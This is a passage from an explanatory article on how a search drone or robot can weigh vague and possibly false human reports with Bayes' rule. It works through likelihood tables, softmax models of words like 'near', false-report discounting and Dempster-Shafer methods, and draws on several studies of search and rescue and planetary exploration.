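*Random* errors vary from one report to the next, while *systematic* errors push many reports in the same direction. Suppose 25 people estimate how far away the hiker was, with random errors of typically about 50 metres. Their average will typically be off by about 10 metres, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of reports. But if everyone also underestimates the distance across the valley by 100 metres, the average will still be about 100 metres too short, however many people the robot asks.

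The same applies to missed targets. If each viewer independently misses a person 34 per cent of the time, three viewers will all miss him only 4 per cent of the time. But the Croatian figure is an average, and some people in the pictures were much harder to find than others. Only 12 per cent of unaided participants found the hardest one, whose black or white clothes blended in with shadows and stones. Three viewers would all miss that person 68 per cent of the time. A robot that used the average would be far too confident that the area was empty.

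Brief lapses of attention and small slips in marking a map are mostly random, but camouflage, rare targets, a misleading display and a poor view affect many people in the same way. For example, dense forest can hide the ground from both ordinary and thermal cameras, according to AOPA's *Drone study reveals potential and limits*. Thermal images are also hard to interpret, and *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2023) warns that animals can look like people in them. In such cases, a team on foot would be more useful than another person watching the same video.

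One person's errors can be systematic too. An operator who has misread a robot's heading will misplace everyone she sees through its camera. Lies are worse still, because the liar chooses what to misreport. We can't estimate how often a hoaxer lies from the error rates of willing volunteers.

None of these studies measured misses, false sightings or marking errors in a real rescue. The Norwegian Police report that drones had a relatively low success rate in locating missing people during a trial period, but some of those people may never have been in view, so this isn't a miss rate. Researchers know where everyone is in a staged search, but in a real one, a team that finds nobody at the reported spot often can't tell whether the witness was wrong or the missing person had moved on. Rescue services could measure some of these errors by keeping the video and the reports and comparing them after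 they find the person.

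## Turning a statement into a likelihood

To use a remark about the hiker, the drone needs the remark's likelihood for each place he could be. With only four sectors, a designer can write these likelihoods in a table. Suppose a walker who is describing the right hiker names the correct sector with probability 0.85 and each wrong sector with probability 0.05.

| Where he is | Says "A" | Says "B" | Says "C" | Says "D" |
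|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

Each row adds up to 1 because the walker names exactly one sector. The drone reads down a column, since it knows what she said but not where he is. If she says "D", Bayes' rule works as it did for the failed search:

| Sector | Prior | Likelihood of "D" | Product | Posterior |
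|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.085 | 0.65 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.130 | 1.00 |

D rises from 0.10 to 0.65. It stays below 0.85 because D was an unlikely sector to begin with. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the entries in the column, here 17 to 1. If the walker tended to say "D" whenever she was unsure, the entries for A, B and C would be larger and the drone would learn less from hearing it. (These numbers leave out the chance that she saw a different hiker, which needs its own calculation.)

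### "Near the lake, to the north"

A table can't list every point on a map, and many remarks don't name a sector. For a remark such as "he is near the lake, to the north", the designer needs a formula that gives a probability at any point. A common choice is the *softmax* function, which Ahmed, Sample and colleagues (2011), in *Categorical Soft Data Fusion via Variational Bayesian Importance Sampling*, write as:

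P(label j | position x) = e^(w_j·x + b_j) ÷ the sum of e^(w_k·x + b_k) over all labels k

Each label's score is its weight w times the position, plus a constant b called the bias. The formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so the labels must cover every case without overlapping.

The first example uses distance from the centre of a small lake, d, measured in hundreds of metres. The labels "at the lake", "near the lake" and "far from the lake" have scores of 0, 2d − 2 and 4d − 12. At 300 metres the scores are 0, 4 and 0, so the probability of "near" is e^4 ÷ (1 + e^4 + 1), or 0.96. Two labels are equally likely where their scores are equal, which puts the boundaries of "near" at 100 and 500 metres. The difference between the weights determines how sharply the probability shifts from one label to the next. Doubling every weight and bias would leave the boundaries in place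 but cut the probability of "near" at 600 metres from 0.12 to 0.02.

Direction works the same way in two dimensions. If x and y are the distances east and north of the lake, again in hundreds of metres, the labels "north", "south", "east" and "west" can have the scores y, −y, x and −x. The boundaries then run diagonally from the lake, and each label covers a quarter of the map. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole remark:

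| If the hiker is | "Near" | "To the north" | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m north of the lake | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 300 m north-east | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 600 m north | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 300 m east | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 300 m south | 0.96 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The drone calculates the last column for every cell of its map and then applies Bayes' rule. Zheng, Bayazit and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial Language Understanding for Object Search in Partially Observed City-scale Environments*, also multiply the likelihoods of the parts of a description, but use a bell curve for "near". Multiplying assumes that errors in the parts are independent. This is reasonable when the errors come from loose wording, but a walker who is thinking of the wrong lake will get both parts wrong.

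A designer can learn the weights from labelled examples or calculate them from the geometry. *Data-Free/Data-Sparse Softmax Parameter Estimation with Structured Class Geometries* (Ahmed, 2018) showed that someone who knows where the boundaries should fall can find the weights by solving linear equations, with little or no training data. The lake's scores come from a calculation of this kind, which puts the boundaries at 100 and 500 metres, makes neighbouring weights differ by 2, and solves for the biases.

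On a map, the boundary between any two softmax regions is a straight line, so a single region can't be a ring or have a dent in it. "Near the building" describes a ring, so it needs several softmax regions added together. For positions along a line, Ahmed and colleagues built "nearby" by adding the probabilities of "near east" and "near west".

### From a drawing to a formula

The clearing where the hiker liked to camp may not be on the drone's map. In the HARPS system, a person can draw around such a place and label it. In an example from Burks and colleagues, a roughly rectangular outline contained 661 points. The software first found the *convex hull*, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around the points. The hull had 21 corners, and the software repeatedly removed the one where the outline bent least until four were left. From these it built a softmax model with one label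 for the area inside and one each for the north, south, east and west sides.

For a square clearing 200 metres wide, with x and y measured from its centre in hundreds of metres, "inside" could have a score of 0 and "north" a score of 4(y − 1). The two scores are equal at the northern edge, where y is 1. The other three sides have scores of the same form. The probability of "inside" is then 0.93 at the centre, 0.49 in the middle of an edge and 0.02 at 100 metres straight out from there.

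This method needs only a rough drawing, but the designer has to choose the number of corners in advance. The convex hull also fills in any dents, so the outline of a horseshoe-shaped lake would include the land between its arms. More drawings don't always help, because each new landmark gives the planner more possible questions to consider. In simulation, the drone did best when the person added about one drawing a minute.

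### Nothing in the clearing

If the walker says the hiker is not in the clearing, the drone can subtract the probability of "inside" from 1. But this covers only uncertainty about where the clearing ends. She may also have overlooked him. If she would notice him 66 per cent of the time, like the average unaided participant in the Croatian study, the likelihood of her remark is 1 − 0.66 × the probability of "inside":

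| If the hiker is | Assuming she never misses him | Assuming she misses him 34% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| At the centre of the clearing | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| On the northern edge | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| 100 m north of the edge | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A drone that used the first column would lower its probability for the centre nearly six times as much as it should.

Negative statements also change the shape of the belief. If the drone thought the hiker was probably somewhere around the clearing, "not in the clearing" cuts a hole in the middle and leaves a ring. Burks, Loefgren and Ahmed (2018) warn in *Optimal Continuous State POMDP Planning with Semantic Observations* that methods which assume a single bell curve can lose much of this information. The average position in a ring is its centre, so such a method could send the drone back to the clearing. Their planner instead uses a sum of many bell curves,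 which can represent holes and several peaks.

Multiplying a bell curve by a softmax function doesn't produce another bell curve, so the robot has to approximate the result. In one of Ahmed and colleagues' examples, an object was probably about 1.5 metres west of a landmark, and a person reported that it was "near west". The exact calculation gave a variance of 1.10, but an earlier approximation gave 0.21, which made the estimate look more than twice as precise as it was. Their improved method gave 1.06. A drone that stores one probability per map cell avoids this problem but needs more computation.

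Ahmed and colleagues also tried negative statements with a real robot, which looked for five traffic cones among walls in an indoor area of 5 by 10.5 metres. A person who could see only part of the area chose messages from menus, in the form "Something (or Nothing) is behind Wall 2". Within 15 minutes, the team found all five cones in two searches and four in the third. Without the messages, the best search found two. Three searches are too few to show how large the benefit is. The person sent an average of 61 messages per search, partly because it took several to shift the robot's belief. The robot may therefore have counted some sightings more than once.

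### Wrong answers and silence

HARPS describes a person by two numbers. *Accuracy* is the probability that an answer is right, and *availability* is the probability that she answers. If the walker has an availability of 0.9, every entry in the four-sector table shrinks by a tenth, so 0.85 becomes 0.765 and 0.05 becomes 0.045. A fifth column, for silence, contains 0.10 in every row. Because silence is equally likely wherever the hiker is, it leaves the belief unchanged.

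That assumption suits someone too busy to answer a question, but not a volunteer who has promised to call if the hiker appears on her camera. Suppose she watches sector B, is at her screen 60 per cent of the time, and reports him 80 per cent of the time when she is there and he is in view. If he is in B, she calls with probability 0.48 and stays silent with probability 0.52. If we ignore false alarms, she always stays silent when he is elsewhere. Her silence therefore lowers the probability that he is in B from 0.30 to 0.18. A drone that assumed she never left her screen would lower it to 0.08.

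Burks and colleagues tested accuracy and availability in simulation before they tried the system with people. With both set to 0.9, the drone caught its moving target in 82 per cent of 250 runs, compared with 63 per cent without human input. They then varied the simulated person's true accuracy and the accuracy that the robot assumed. Yes-or-no answers that were right half the time were no better than no answers. Answers right only 30 per cent of the time could still help, because the robot could treat a "yes" as evidence for "no". The assumed accuracy had no clear effect overall, though the robot did slightly better when it underestimated the person's accuracy than when it overestimated it. Higher true availability led to more captures, but the robot's assumption about availability had little effect.

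HARPS assigns the same probability to every wrong label. Burks and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because people mistake "east" for "north-east" more often than for "west". Suppose there are eight compass labels and a walker is right 86 per cent of the time. An even split gives each of the seven wrong labels a probability of 0.02. A more realistic table might give each neighbouring direction 0.06 and the other five 0.004 each.

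The difference between the tables matters once a search fails. Suppose all eight directions are equally likely at first and the walker says "east". With either table, the drone searches east first. After two failed searches there, each with the usual 0.2 chance of a miss, the realistic table makes north-east and south-east the most likely directions. With the even table, the drone searches east a third time, and if that fails too, the other seven directions are tied, so due west is as good a choice as north-east. A softmax model avoids the tie more naturally, because neighbouring labels are both fairly likely close to their boundary.

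### Learning what people mean by "near"

In all these models, a designer decides what shape a word describes. The neural network in *Spatial Language Likelihood Grounding Network for Bayesian Fusion of Human-Robot Observations* learns the shapes from people instead. A language model first splits a sentence such as "The bag is near Building 7" into a target (the bag), a relation (near) and a landmark (Building 7). The network then takes the relation, a picture of the map and one location on it. It processes the map at several levels of detail, because some relations depend on the exact line of a wall and others on the wider surroundings. It outputs the probability that the relation describes that location. Repeating this for every location produces a likelihood over the whole map, which the robot can use in Bayes' rule.

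The researchers collected answers from 56 online workers about 35 map regions in Bangkok and Washington, DC. The workers saw a marked location beside a landmark and said yes or no to each of ten relations that might describe it, such as "at", "next to" and "in front of". The researchers kept the workers' disagreements instead of taking a majority vote. If seven workers out of ten called a place "near", the network should learn a probability of about 0.7. They trained the network first on artificial examples with clear answers, then on ones with uncertain answers, and finally on the workers' answers for 2,404 locations in 21 of the regions.

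The test used 2,782 locations in the other 14 regions. The network predicted the workers' answers about as well as formulas written by experts and tuned on the same data. Its average error score was 0.384, compared with 0.387 for the formulas, where lower is better and random guesses scored 1.015. A score of 0.384 corresponds to giving the worker's actual answer a probability of about 0.68. The network's errors also varied less than the formulas' errors. The network learned patterns in the workers' answers that the experts had missed. For example, people judged "near" for small buildings with dents in their walls as if the dents were filled in, which suggests that the convex hull in HARPS is a fair approximation for small landmarks.

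The researchers then simulated 150 searches for a suspicious bag on maps of three Thai cities. A person watched fixed security cameras and typed remarks such as "The bag is not in front of Building 8". The robot moved at 1 metre per second towards the most probable location. Its detector had a range of 25 metres and was right 80 per cent of the time, both when the bag was there and when it wasn't.

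| Information used | Average steps to find the bag | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human and robot | 1,054 | 100% within 4,043 steps |
| Human only | 1,804 | levelled off at 94% after 4,807 steps |
| Robot only | 2,021 | levelled off at 96% after 4,872 steps, reached 100% at 8,300 |
| Neither | 8,411 | below 100% at 10,000 steps |

Combining the two sources cut the average search by 48 per cent compared with the robot alone and by 42 per cent compared with the person alone. Unlike a real witness, though, the person couldn't mistake another object for the bag, because the interface marked its true position on her map whenever it was in view of a camera. The experiment shows that a robot can use vague descriptions of a correct sighting, but it doesn't show how well the robot copes with false sightings.

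The yes-or-no training questions also differ slightly from what a robot needs to know. A worker might agree that someone standing in a doorway is "near" the building, but a witness would probably say "at the door". So when a witness says "near", the robot should be less inclined to look in the doorway than the workers' answers suggest.

### Errors of interpretation

In the bag searches, about a third of the sentences contained a typing error, but the language model interpreted 97.7 per cent of all sentences correctly. Related models can also interpret descriptions of appearance. *Spatial-Semantic Uncertainty in VLM-Based Target Search* (2026) describes a robot that compares the objects it sees with a phrase such as "red barrel with a circular blue lid". The phrase doesn't indicate where to look, so the robot first finds some candidates and then uses the phrase to update the probability that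 each one is the target.

The remaining mistakes can be serious. If the drone asks about sector D and the walker replies "he is not in D", the four-sector table would lower the probability of D from 0.10 to about 0.02. If the software drops the word "not", the probability rises to 0.65. Wakayama and Ahmed list several points where such errors can arise. A speech recogniser might hear "good calcite specimen" as "good cow sight specimen", or a parser might fail to recognise "centre of the crater" as a place on the map. They separate these problems from whether the scientist really saw calcite. A robot should also record them separately, or it might rate a person as unreliable when its own software misread her.

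A sentence can also have several reasonable meanings. Zheng and colleagues asked online workers to describe where objects were on maps of five US cities, then simulated a robot's search for them. For phrases such as "in front of the bank", a neural network used the surrounding streets and buildings to predict which side the speaker meant.

On descriptions containing "front", the robot averaged 422 points when the network's guess pointed towards the object and −209 when it pointed the wrong way. A simpler method, which searched around any landmark mentioned and ignored the preposition, averaged 256 on the first group and 281 on the second. Zheng and colleagues also tried a mixture that gave the network's interpretation a weight of 0.6 and divided the rest among looser readings, such as "near the bank". It averaged 223 when the guess was right and 94 when it was wrong.

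The simpler method had the highest average across all such descriptions, but there were only 25 of them and the margins of error overlapped widely. For "near", which doesn't depend on the speaker's viewpoint, the full method averaged 281 points and the simpler one 98. A robot should therefore hedge when a word depends on a viewpoint it has to guess. A language model that returns one interpretation of "in front of", without alternatives, gives the robot no way to hedge.

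### Vague and false

The lake formula allows for the vagueness of "near" but not for the chance that the walker saw someone else. It gives "near" a probability of 0.12 at 600 metres because some people would still call that near. At 2 kilometres from the lake, the probability is about one in ten trillion. If the walker was wrong and the hiker is that far away, the drone will almost never look there, much as it never left D after setting the other sectors to zero.

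In an example calculated by Ahmed and colleagues, a robot expected an object about 9 metres west of a landmark, with a typical error of 2.8 metres. A single report of "near east" moved its estimate to 2.1 metres east. That shift is correct if the report is true, but a person who had mistaken one object for another would have moved the estimate just as far.

To allow for the chance that the walker was thinking of the wrong lake, the drone should keep some probability in every place its prior allows, in proportion to that prior. If she was mistaken, the hiker could be in any of those places, including ones far from any lake. Widening "near" instead would only make the drone search a larger area around the wrong lake.

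## Discounting a report that may be false

If the walker who says "he is in sector D" saw a different hiker, her report depends on where that hiker was and is no evidence about the missing man. The drone can't tell which hiker she saw, but it can calculate how likely she would be to say this in each case and average the two, weighting each by the probability of that case.

Let e be her false-report rate, the chance that her report doesn't describe the hiker, before the drone considers what she said. A designer can estimate it from her past reports or from studies of similar people. If the report is true, its likelihood comes from the four-sector table. If it is false, the simplest assumption is that she was equally likely to make any of the H statements open to her, which gives each one a probability of 1/H wherever the hiker is. The weighted average is:

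P(statement | position) = (1 − e) × P(statement | position, true report) + e ÷ H

Suppose e is 0.2. She can name four sectors, so e ÷ H is 0.05. The likelihood of "D" is then 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.73 if the hiker is in D, and 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.09 if he is anywhere else.

| Sector | Prior | Likelihood of "D" | Product | Posterior | Posterior with full trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.036 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
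| B | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.027 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.018 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.073 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.154 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

D rises from 0.10 to 0.47, compared with 0.65 if the drone assumes that she saw the right man.

A report is false here if the walker saw someone other than the hiker, even if she names the right sector by luck. If she saw the hiker but named the wrong sector, her report is true but contains an error, which the 0.05 entries in the four-sector table already cover. Overall, this walker names the right sector 73 per cent of the time. A designer who measured the walker's mistakes at 27 per cent and entered 0.27 as e, while keeping the same table, would count some of those mistakes twice.

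The extra term also fixes the problem with "near the lake, to the north". Three distance labels and four directions make 12 possible remarks, so e ÷ H is about 0.017. The likelihood of the remark is then 0.72 at 300 metres north of the lake and 0.017 at 2 kilometres, a ratio of 43 to 1, compared with trillions to 1 without the term.

### The chance that she was wrong

Once the drone knows what the walker said, it can recalculate the probability that her report is false:

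P(false | statement) = (e ÷ H) ÷ [(e ÷ H) + (1 − e) × P(statement | true report)]

The last quantity is the total that Bayes' rule divides by when the drone trusts her fully, which was 0.130 for "D". The drone has to calculate this total anyway, so the check adds almost no computation. The probability that her report is false is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.104), or 0.32.

The posterior is a mixture of the old belief and the fully updated one, with this probability as the weight:

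posterior = P(false | statement) × prior + P(true | statement) × fully updated belief

For D, this is 0.32 × 0.10 + 0.68 × 0.65, which again gives 0.47. The result depends on which sector she names:

| She says | Probability of saying this in a true report | Probability that the report is false | Belief in the named sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.40 → 0.84 |
| "B" | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.30 → 0.78 |
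| "C" | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.20 → 0.67 |
| "D" | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.10 → 0.47 |

The drone started with the same false-report rate of 0.2 in every row, but it ends up more than twice as doubtful of "D" as of "A". A false report is equally likely to name any sector, so it names D a quarter of the time. A true report names D only 13 per cent of the time, because the hiker probably isn't there. Hearing "D" therefore raises the probability that the report is false. Averaged over everything she might say, that probability is still 0.2.

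A cruder method would give the old belief a weight of 0.2 whatever she said. It would put D at 0.54 after the surprising report, which is too high if the table's assumptions are right.

Later evidence also changes how likely it is that the walker's report was false. If the drone searches D and finds nothing, the probability of D falls to 0.15 and A is again the most likely area, at 0.38. The probability that her report was false rises from 0.32 to 0.48.

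### Two missing people

Wakayama and Ahmed call this method *probabilistic semantic data association*. They adapted it from target tracking, where a radar may pick up several signals and the software has to judge which came from the aircraft. With human reports, the software instead has to judge which of several objects a single statement describes, if any.

Suppose a trail runner is missing as well as the hiker, and the drone's probabilities for her are 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60 for sectors A to D. A walker says she saw "someone" in D. Before considering the sector, the drone gives a probability of 0.2 to a false report and 0.4 each to the hiker and the runner. It then multiplies each of these by the probability that such a report would name D:

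| Who she saw | Prior | Probability of "D" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither of them | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 15.9% |
| The hiker | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.052 | 16.6% |
| The runner | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.212 | 67.5% |

In general, the probability that the statement describes person i is:

p_i × P(statement | it describes i) ÷ [(e ÷ H) + the sum of p_s × P(statement | it describes s) over all persons s]

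Here p_i is the prior probability that a report describes person i. The drone updates each person's map by that person's share and leaves the rest of the map unchanged. The probability that the runner is in D rises from 0.60 to 0.84, while the probability that the hiker is there rises only from 0.10 to 0.19.

The two maps are now linked, so if a ground team finds the runner in A, the probability that the walker saw the hiker rises from about 17 to 43 per cent. Wakayama and Ahmed's method stores a separate belief for each object, which loses this link but keeps the calculation small.

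Anyone programming the method should use the paper's equation 11, which includes the priors p_i, rather than its Algorithm 2, which omits them. In this example, omitting them would cut the probability of a false report from 16 to 7 per cent. It is unclear which version produced the paper's results.

### Four rocks on a simulated Mars

Wakayama and Ahmed tested the method in a simulated survey of a 50-metre-square site on Mars. A rover had to find four rocks: a large calcite, a round calcite, a large pyroxene and a round pyroxene. Its detector covered only 9 square metres in front of it. A simulated astronaut in orbit could see the views from the rover's navigation camera and from a drone that flew back and forth over the site.

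Every eight time steps, the astronaut had an 80 per cent chance of sending a remark such as "Some good pyroxene is far left to the rover". Sightings were false 10 per cent of the time with the rover's camera and 20 per cent with the drone's, which was less steady. The astronaut named the mineral but not the size or shape, so the rover had to work out both which specimen the remark described and whether the remark was true.

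The rover averaged its maps for the rocks it hadn't found and drove towards the highest point. A run succeeded if it found all four within 250 steps. The run ended early if the highest point was where the rover already stood, because it then had nowhere to go. The researchers compared five ways of handling a sighting, with 20 runs each:

| Method | Successful runs | Average rocks found | Average distance in successful runs |
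|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only, ignoring the astronaut | 0 | 2.4 | – |
| Full trust | 0 | 1.4 | – |
| Fixed discount | 14 | 3.4 | 148 m |
| Single best hypothesis | 5 | 2.15 | 113 m |
| Full method | 19 | 3.95 | 143 m |

When the rover fully trusted human reports, it found fewer rocks than it did without any help. False sightings lowered the probability it assigned to the places where the rocks really were. This version of the rover also applied every sighting of a mineral to both specimens of that mineral, so even a true report about the round calcite made its estimate of the large one's location wrong.

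The fixed discount ignored the content of the report. If a report could describe N specimens, then for each one the discount gave the updated belief a weight of 1/N and the old belief the remainder. With two candidates, half of the old belief survived, so the rover could recover from a false report. With only one, the rover trusted the report fully and often got stuck in the wrong place. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a constant discount would do if it always allowed for false reports. The gap between 14 and 19 may also be due to chance, which would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in eleven if the two methods were equally good.

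The version with a single best hypothesis calculated the same probabilities as the full method, then kept only the most probable explanation. If the probabilities were 0.1 for a false report, 0.5 for the round calcite and 0.4 for the large one, the rover updated its belief about the round calcite as if that explanation were certain and discarded the other half of the probability. When the choice was wrong and the rock was far from the reported place, almost no probability remained near the rock, and the run ended as it did with full trust. If each of ten choices has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 11 per cent. Only five runs succeeded, and although they were short, they may have been the easy ones.

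Keeping only one hypothesis can also make a robot ignore people who are right. Suppose the drone's walkers have a false-report rate of 0.4. After one of them says "D", the probability that the report is false is 0.56, so the drone keeps its old belief and leaves D at 0.10. It would do the same if a second walker independently said "D", and however many more people agreed. The full method would put D at 0.71 after two reports.

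In one run with the full method, the astronaut wrongly reported calcite just ahead of the rover. The rover put the probability of a false report at 0.47, so it kept much of its old belief. It drove to the spot and found nothing. The probability around the real calcite then rose again until the rover found it.

If the robot stores its belief as a sum of bell curves and keeps every hypothesis, each report doubles the number of curves, so ten reports would turn one curve into 1,024. The rover therefore merged similar curves until 25 were left for each rock.

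No people took part in the simulation. The program generated the astronaut's remarks from the same formulas that the rover used to interpret them, and added errors at a constant rate that was given to the rover. The simulated astronaut was always right when reporting no calcite in view, whereas real observers often miss people and objects. The results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not how well it would work with a tired volunteer.

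A follow-up, *Observation-Augmented Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits for Robotic Search and Exploration* (Wakayama and Ahmed, 2023), simulated a lander on an icy moon that had to learn which of several sites was richest in a chosen mineral. Simulated scientists on Earth sent their opinions about 90 minutes after each batch of data. The lander's score was how far it fell short of always choosing the best site over 100 choices. With false-report rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the lander again did better with the full method than when it trusted the scientists completely or ignored them. Even at 0.6, the reports were useful, because the correct one of four mineral categories would still be the most common answer.

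### When the assumed rate is wrong

The Mars rover was given the astronaut's error rate, but a real robot has only an estimate. Wakayama and Ahmed therefore varied both the true rate and the rate the rover assumed. The rover succeeded less often when it assumed too low a rate. It did well when the assumed rate was correct or too high, except when the true rate was 0.5. At that rate, even a rover with the correct rate often failed, mainly because it ran out of time.

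The lake remark shows why caution is safer. A report can shift the odds between a spot 300 metres north of the lake and one 2 kilometres away by these amounts:

| Assumed false-report rate | Shift in the odds from one report | Failed searches near the lake to undo the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 1,000 to 1 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 43 to 1 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 17 to 1 | 2 |

A search of the right place has a 0.2 chance of missing the hiker, so each failed search cuts the odds that the hiker is there by a factor of five. If the actual rate of false reports is 0.2 and the drone assumes 0.01, a false report leads to two extra searches in the wrong place, which use up flying time. If it assumes 0.4, a true report still favours the right place by 17 to 1, and a second independent report would raise that to about 280 to 1, so the drone can make up for too much caution by getting more reports.

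The drone can be too cautious. As the assumed rate of false reports approaches 1, the likelihood becomes the same everywhere and the drone ignores everyone.

### A bias towards what the robot already believes

The method seems to discount a report less when it agrees with what the robot already believes. If the hiker is in D, the drone assigns a 0.14 chance of being wrong to a walker who wrongly reports A, and a 0.32 chance to one who correctly reports D. Wakayama and Ahmed's own illustration shows the same pattern. They applied three remarks about a calcite rock, two false and one true, to the same starting belief. One false remark pointed to an area the rover already favoured, and the rover discounted it less than the true remark.

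The drone doesn't apply an extra penalty to surprising reports, because it uses the same likelihoods for every sector, 0.73 for the one named and 0.09 for each of the others. Any report therefore multiplies the odds of the named sector by about 8. A report naming A raises its odds from 0.67 to 5.4, while one naming D raises its odds from 0.11 to 0.9, which is lower only because D started lower. The drone would become biased if it used its verdicts to rate people. Walkers who brought unexpected news would then be rated less reliable even when they were right, and the drone would give less weight to their later reports.

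More reports can also overcome a mistaken prior. If a second walker independently says "D", the drone raises the probability of D from 0.47 to 0.88 and gives her only a 0.13 chance of being wrong. But if both walkers saw the same other hiker, the drone would confidently reach the wrong conclusion.

Wakayama and Ahmed tested the method with a poor prior by putting the rocks in places to which the prior gave a low probability. The rover found all four rocks in 14 of 20 runs, down from 19. The researchers also put the rocks and some decoys close together, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the prior. They didn't report how the other methods did in this test. The probabilities for the true places were also low rather than zero, and no number of reports could have raised a probability of zero.

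The objection is stronger against the assumption that false reports are spread evenly. Suppose the coordinator has told the walkers where she expects the hiker to be, and those who mistake someone else for him name sectors in proportion to her prior. A false report then names A 40 per cent of the time and D only 10 per cent. The drone should give a report of "A" a 0.21 probability of being false and a report of "D" 0.16, so the more surprising report is now more credible. The probability of D should rise to 0.56 instead of 0.47.

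This pattern is plausible, because expectations affect what people report. Popular trails would have a similar effect, because they have more hikers who could be mistaken for the missing one. Wakayama and Ahmed note that a designer could replace the even spread with a more detailed model, but someone would have to find out what people say when they are wrong.

### Leaving the doubt unassigned

*Dempster-Shafer theory* lets a robot assign weight, called *mass*, to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. If the drone has no information about where the hiker is, it can put a mass of 1 on the set of all four sectors, written Θ, instead of 0.25 on each.

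*Evidence combination for a large number of sources* (2017) gives the rule for discounting a source whose reliability is α, a number from 0 to 1:

m′(S) = α × m(S) for every set S smaller than Θ

m′(Θ) = 1 − α + α × m(Θ)

Suppose the walker would always name the right sector if she had seen the right man, and α is 0.8. Her report starts with a mass of 1 on D. Discounting leaves 0.8 on D and moves 0.2 to Θ, because the report might be worthless, in which case he could be in any sector, including D.

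The drone then combines this with its prior using *Dempster's rule*. The rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and gives the product to the possibilities that both allow. It discards the product if they have no possibility in common, then rescales the rest to sum to 1. Here, A, B and C each keep a fifth of their prior and D keeps all of its own, which gives 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.10. Dividing by their total of 0.28 puts D at 0.36.

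With the same perfectly accurate walker and a false-report rate of 0.2, the mixture likelihood would put D at 0.65. The difference comes from the division by H. In the mixture, a mistaken walker says "D" only a quarter of the time, so hearing it is stronger evidence that she is right. Dempster-Shafer discounting makes no assumption about what a mistaken walker would say, and its result is the same as if she would certainly have said "D". This avoids an assumption that could be wrong, but the drone learns less from each report.

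Discounting also helps when witnesses contradict each other. *Medical Image Segmentation with Belief Function Theory and Deep Learning* (2023) states that Dempster's rule can't combine logically contradictory evidence. If one walker puts all her mass on A and another puts all hers on D, every product is a contradiction, so no mass remains to rescale. If the drone first discounts both reports with an α of 0.8, it gets 0.44 on A, 0.44 on D and 0.11 on Θ, before it considers its prior.

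The rule needs a value for α in advance, just as the mixture needs e. *Evidence combination for a large number of sources* describes one proposal, which is to lower α for sources that conflict with the others. On a search, this would give less weight to the only walker who saw the right man if everyone else had seen a lookalike.

*Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and contextual discounting* (2023) describes *contextual discounting*, a refinement that lets reliability depend on the true state. A walker might be reliable if the hiker is on open ground in A but much less reliable if he is among the trees in D. A designer could get a similar effect in the mixture by giving e a different value for each sector.

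### Statements as uncertain regions

Bishop and Ristic (2013), in *Fusion of spatially referring natural language statements with random set theoretic likelihoods*, use a method based on *random sets*, which in this setting are regions whose outlines are uncertain. Each statement produces a "generalised likelihood", and the robot applies these one after another to build up a map. In the usual form of such a likelihood, the value at a position x is the probability that the region S described by the statement contains x:

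L(x) = P(x is in S)

If "near the lake" is equally likely to mean within 200 metres or within 500 metres, its likelihood is 1 up to 200 metres from the lake, 0.5 from there to 500 metres, and 0 beyond. In *Split Happens!*, LeGrand and Ferrari (2022) track a person in a crowded space using only natural-language statements. They use the simpler case of a region with a known boundary, where the update keeps the prior inside the region, sets it to zero outside and rescales. A false statement would therefore rule out the person's true position, unless the designer separately allowed for false statements.

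One way to do so is to let S be the whole map with probability e:

L(x) = (1 − e) × P(x is in S) + e

For the perfectly accurate walker who says "D", this gives 1 for D and 0.2 for the other sectors. The probability of D is then 0.36, the same as under Dempster-Shafer discounting. These values are also the mixture likelihood without the division by H. If the hiker is in D, the values for the four things the walker could say add up to 1.6, so they aren't ordinary probabilities of her words. Mahler and El-Fallah (2012) nevertheless argue in *The random set approach to nontraditional measurements is rigorously Bayesian* that generalised likelihoods are consistent with Bayes' rule.

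Wakayama and Ahmed write that an earlier version of the method, Bishop and Ristic's *Fusion of natural language propositions*, allows for invalid statements but doesn't use the robot's other evidence to reassess whether a particular statement was right. They add that it can't determine which of several targets a statement describes. That is a serious limitation when two people are missing. The first problem matters less for locating one person, because if a likelihood includes a constant term for false statements, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the old belief when a statement is surprising, even if the software never calculates the probability that the statement was false. That probability is still useful to a coordinator who is deciding which witness to call back.

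The choice between e and e ÷ H depends partly on how people talk to the robot. When they pick from a menu, H is the number of options. In free speech, nobody can count the things a walker might have said. If a designer kept the four-sector table but set H to 40, the probability that "D" is false would fall from 0.32 to 0.05. The drone would then trust the walker almost completely, although her false-report rate was still 0.2.

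## Estimating how reliable each person is

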